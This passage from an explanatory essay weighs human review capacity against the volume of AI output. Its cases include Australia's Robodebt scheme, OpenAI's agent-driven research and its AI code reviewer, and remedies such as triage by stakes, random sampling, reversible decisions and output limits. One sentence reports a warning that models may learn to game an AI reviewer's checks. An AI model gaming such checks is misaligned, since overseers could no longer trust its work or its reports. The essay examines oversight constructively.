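However, no clinician reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would get 90% of the cases sent to them right, so no amount of review could raise accuracy above 90%. The percentages therefore depend on reviewers' accuracy, which an organisation has to measure for itself. A target of 76% would also be far too low for many decisions.

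*The Checking Problem* found that reviewers had to check all the output of a tool that gave no confidence signal, because they had no basis for skipping any of it. When the tool was required to cite sources and state its confidence, they had to check only 49%, and errors stayed within the permitted limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool also check its own work reduced the share to 44%, but it took 2.3 times as long and exceeded the error limit. A buyer short of reviewers should therefore ask a supplier how well the tool's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

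### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the danger of putting volume before accuracy. From 2015 to 2019, it used automated data-matching and simple arithmetic to reclaim supposed welfare overpayments. A Royal Commission published its findings on the scheme in July 2023, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces its overview.

The welfare department had long compared the income people declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office. It used to pick the 20,000 or so files a year with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

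The new plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and the government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Those savings depended on removing people from the process. Staff designing the letters left out the compliance division's phone number so that recipients would respond online. If a recipient didn't explain a discrepancy, the system spread their employer-reported income evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the result.

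Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. If the employer's record gave the whole year as the period of employment, the system would average the earnings to A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those on benefits. The person would then receive a demand for repayment despite having declared everything correctly.

The department had evidence that this would happen often. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so a majority would probably have their income averaged. The department launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilot. It went from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, 76% of the people put through the online system had debts based on averaging. AIhub's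 *the flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding of "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in this phase.

The speed didn't save money. The department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries and never reached the promised savings. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The commission also described families in hardship and reports of a young man's suicide.

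Haste was only one cause. The law required the department to use people's actual fortnightly income, so averaging would have been unlawful even at 20 notices a week. Its sister department's lawyers had raised this problem in 2014. But an officer who asked employers for payslips would have found many of the false debts one at a time, and a slower launch would have exposed the problem while it affected hundreds of people. The commission also doubted that there was much overpaid money left to find, because the 20,000 files reviewed each year had probably already yielded most of it.

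The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended genuine consultation with frontline staff on new programmes, a clear way for people to seek review of automated decisions, and publication of the rules so that independent experts could examine them. It also recommended documenting the basis for the assumptions behind savings targets. For an office using AI, that would mean showing how many cases staff can properly check before promising how many it will process.

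### Review load in AI companies

Companies that build AI have an acute version of the same problem, because their agents can produce work much faster than people can read it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, or about 25 hours per eight-hour day. A researcher who did nothing but review would have 19 minutes for each of those hours.

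Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But an intervention usually means steering a task under way, so this figure doesn't show how much of the finished work anyone checked. OpenAI also says that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. This reserves human time for the decisions with the largest consequences, but people may base them partly on agents' work that nobody has read closely.

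OpenAI's answer for code has been to add an AI reviewer. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that the volume of AI-written code quickly exceeds what people can oversee thoroughly, and they propose automated code review as one of several safeguards. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz says that the AI reviewer checks every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code and that 80% of reactions to it are positive. Trębacz also warns that developers may rely on it too much and that models may learn to game its checks.

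Positive reactions show that developers like the tool, but they don't measure what share of defects is caught by the tool or by the people who read its comments. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly notes that reports of large volumes of code passing through human approval don't show how deeply people reviewed the code, how many defects got through, or whether human approval ever changed the outcome. An outsider would learn more from the share of changes that a person reads, the time spent per change, and the share of seeded defects caught.

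### The case for deciding faster

Delay harms people too. Suppose the benefits office insists on six minutes for every draft but has only 18 hours a day. It can finish 180 drafts a day, so the backlog grows by 220 a day. After four weeks, 4,400 drafts are waiting, and a new claimant will wait almost five weeks for a decision. The share of wrong decisions falls from 10% to 7.7%. Someone with no other income might well prefer a slightly higher risk of error to five weeks without money.

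Slow review can also be worse than a good AI working alone. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right on 80% of the items. People who saw its verdicts averaged 70% to 77%, depending on the group and the display, and the trained tutors often overrode correct suggestions. The EDPS quotes a warning by Crootof and colleagues that combining people and machines can produce "the worst of both worlds", where people make the machine slower and less consistent.

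Speed and accuracy can also improve together. The law students who checked default judgments with an AI assistant were faster and more accurate than those without one, so an organisation that refuses AI help out of caution may be both slower and less accurate.

These are good arguments against making people wait for a review that doesn't improve the decision. They are weaker where a mistake is severe, because an accuracy figure gives wrongly stopping someone's income the same weight as a small miscalculation. The participants in Chen and colleagues' study were also judging praise in a few seconds, and nobody's livelihood depended on their answers.

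Asking who benefits from a fast decision helps an organisation choose its pace. A claimant gains from a quick award, but the people who received Robodebt notices had not been waiting for a decision. The benefits office could therefore send out most awards quickly and spend longer on drafts that refuse, cut or reclaim a benefit. It would still need to check a sample of the awards, because reclaiming an overpayment two years later can also hurt the claimant.

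### Closing the gap between volume and capacity

*Hiring more reviewers* is the obvious remedy, and it doesn't require anyone to rank drafts. It suits an office with a stable caseload where reviewers do improve the drafts. It works less well if the caseload keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that with growth of 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. The calculation is for fields such as patents, where anyone can submit as much as they like. A hospital with a fixed number of patients may be able to keep up.

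*Reviewing by stakes and reversibility* makes the best use of reviewers' hours, as the benefits office shows, and lets them work slowly enough to catch errors. The ranking can be wrong, so this method needs *random sampling* alongside it. Sampling takes little time and reveals when the AI changes, but it doesn't protect people whose drafts aren't sampled, so it is enough on its own only where single errors are tolerable.

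An office can also *delay the effect of a decision and make it easy to reverse*. It might tell a claimant that their benefit will stop in three weeks, keep paying in the meantime, and give a telephone number that reaches someone who can reopen the case. The office can then issue most decisions quickly, and claimants can supply information that only they have. But people have to receive the message and understand it, and in the Robodebt pilots most didn't respond. If a claimant doesn't respond, a person should therefore check the case before the payment stops.

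Reversing a decision is also harder than it sounds when AI agents carry it out. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the error typically entered about a fifth of the way through and became visible much later. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of them. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring an earlier state also can't undo a sent email or a payment, so agents should need approval before such actions, even if they can do everything else without it.

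*Limiting the AI's output* keeps the volume within what people can check. In 2026 the research repository arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month, after a surge that it had linked largely to AI-assisted writing. Such limits are fairly crude, since they hold back good work along with bad. They can also move the load elsewhere. When OpenAI restricted work on one class of models in August 2026, the computing power those models used for one kind of training fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Limits make most sense where the organisation decides how much to produce, unlike a benefits office, which can't tell people to stop claiming. For example, a team that could run four coding agents might run only two if it can't read the work of more.

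*Full automation* is the fastest option and is reasonable where tests show that review doesn't improve the results, mistakes are small and easy to correct, and the law allows it. It would free all 18 hours a day in the benefits office for appeals and audits. The people running Robodebt also expected their system to need hardly any staff, but they hadn't tested whether its debts were real. An office should have that evidence before it removes the reviewers, and should decide in advance at what error rate in the random sample it would bring them back.
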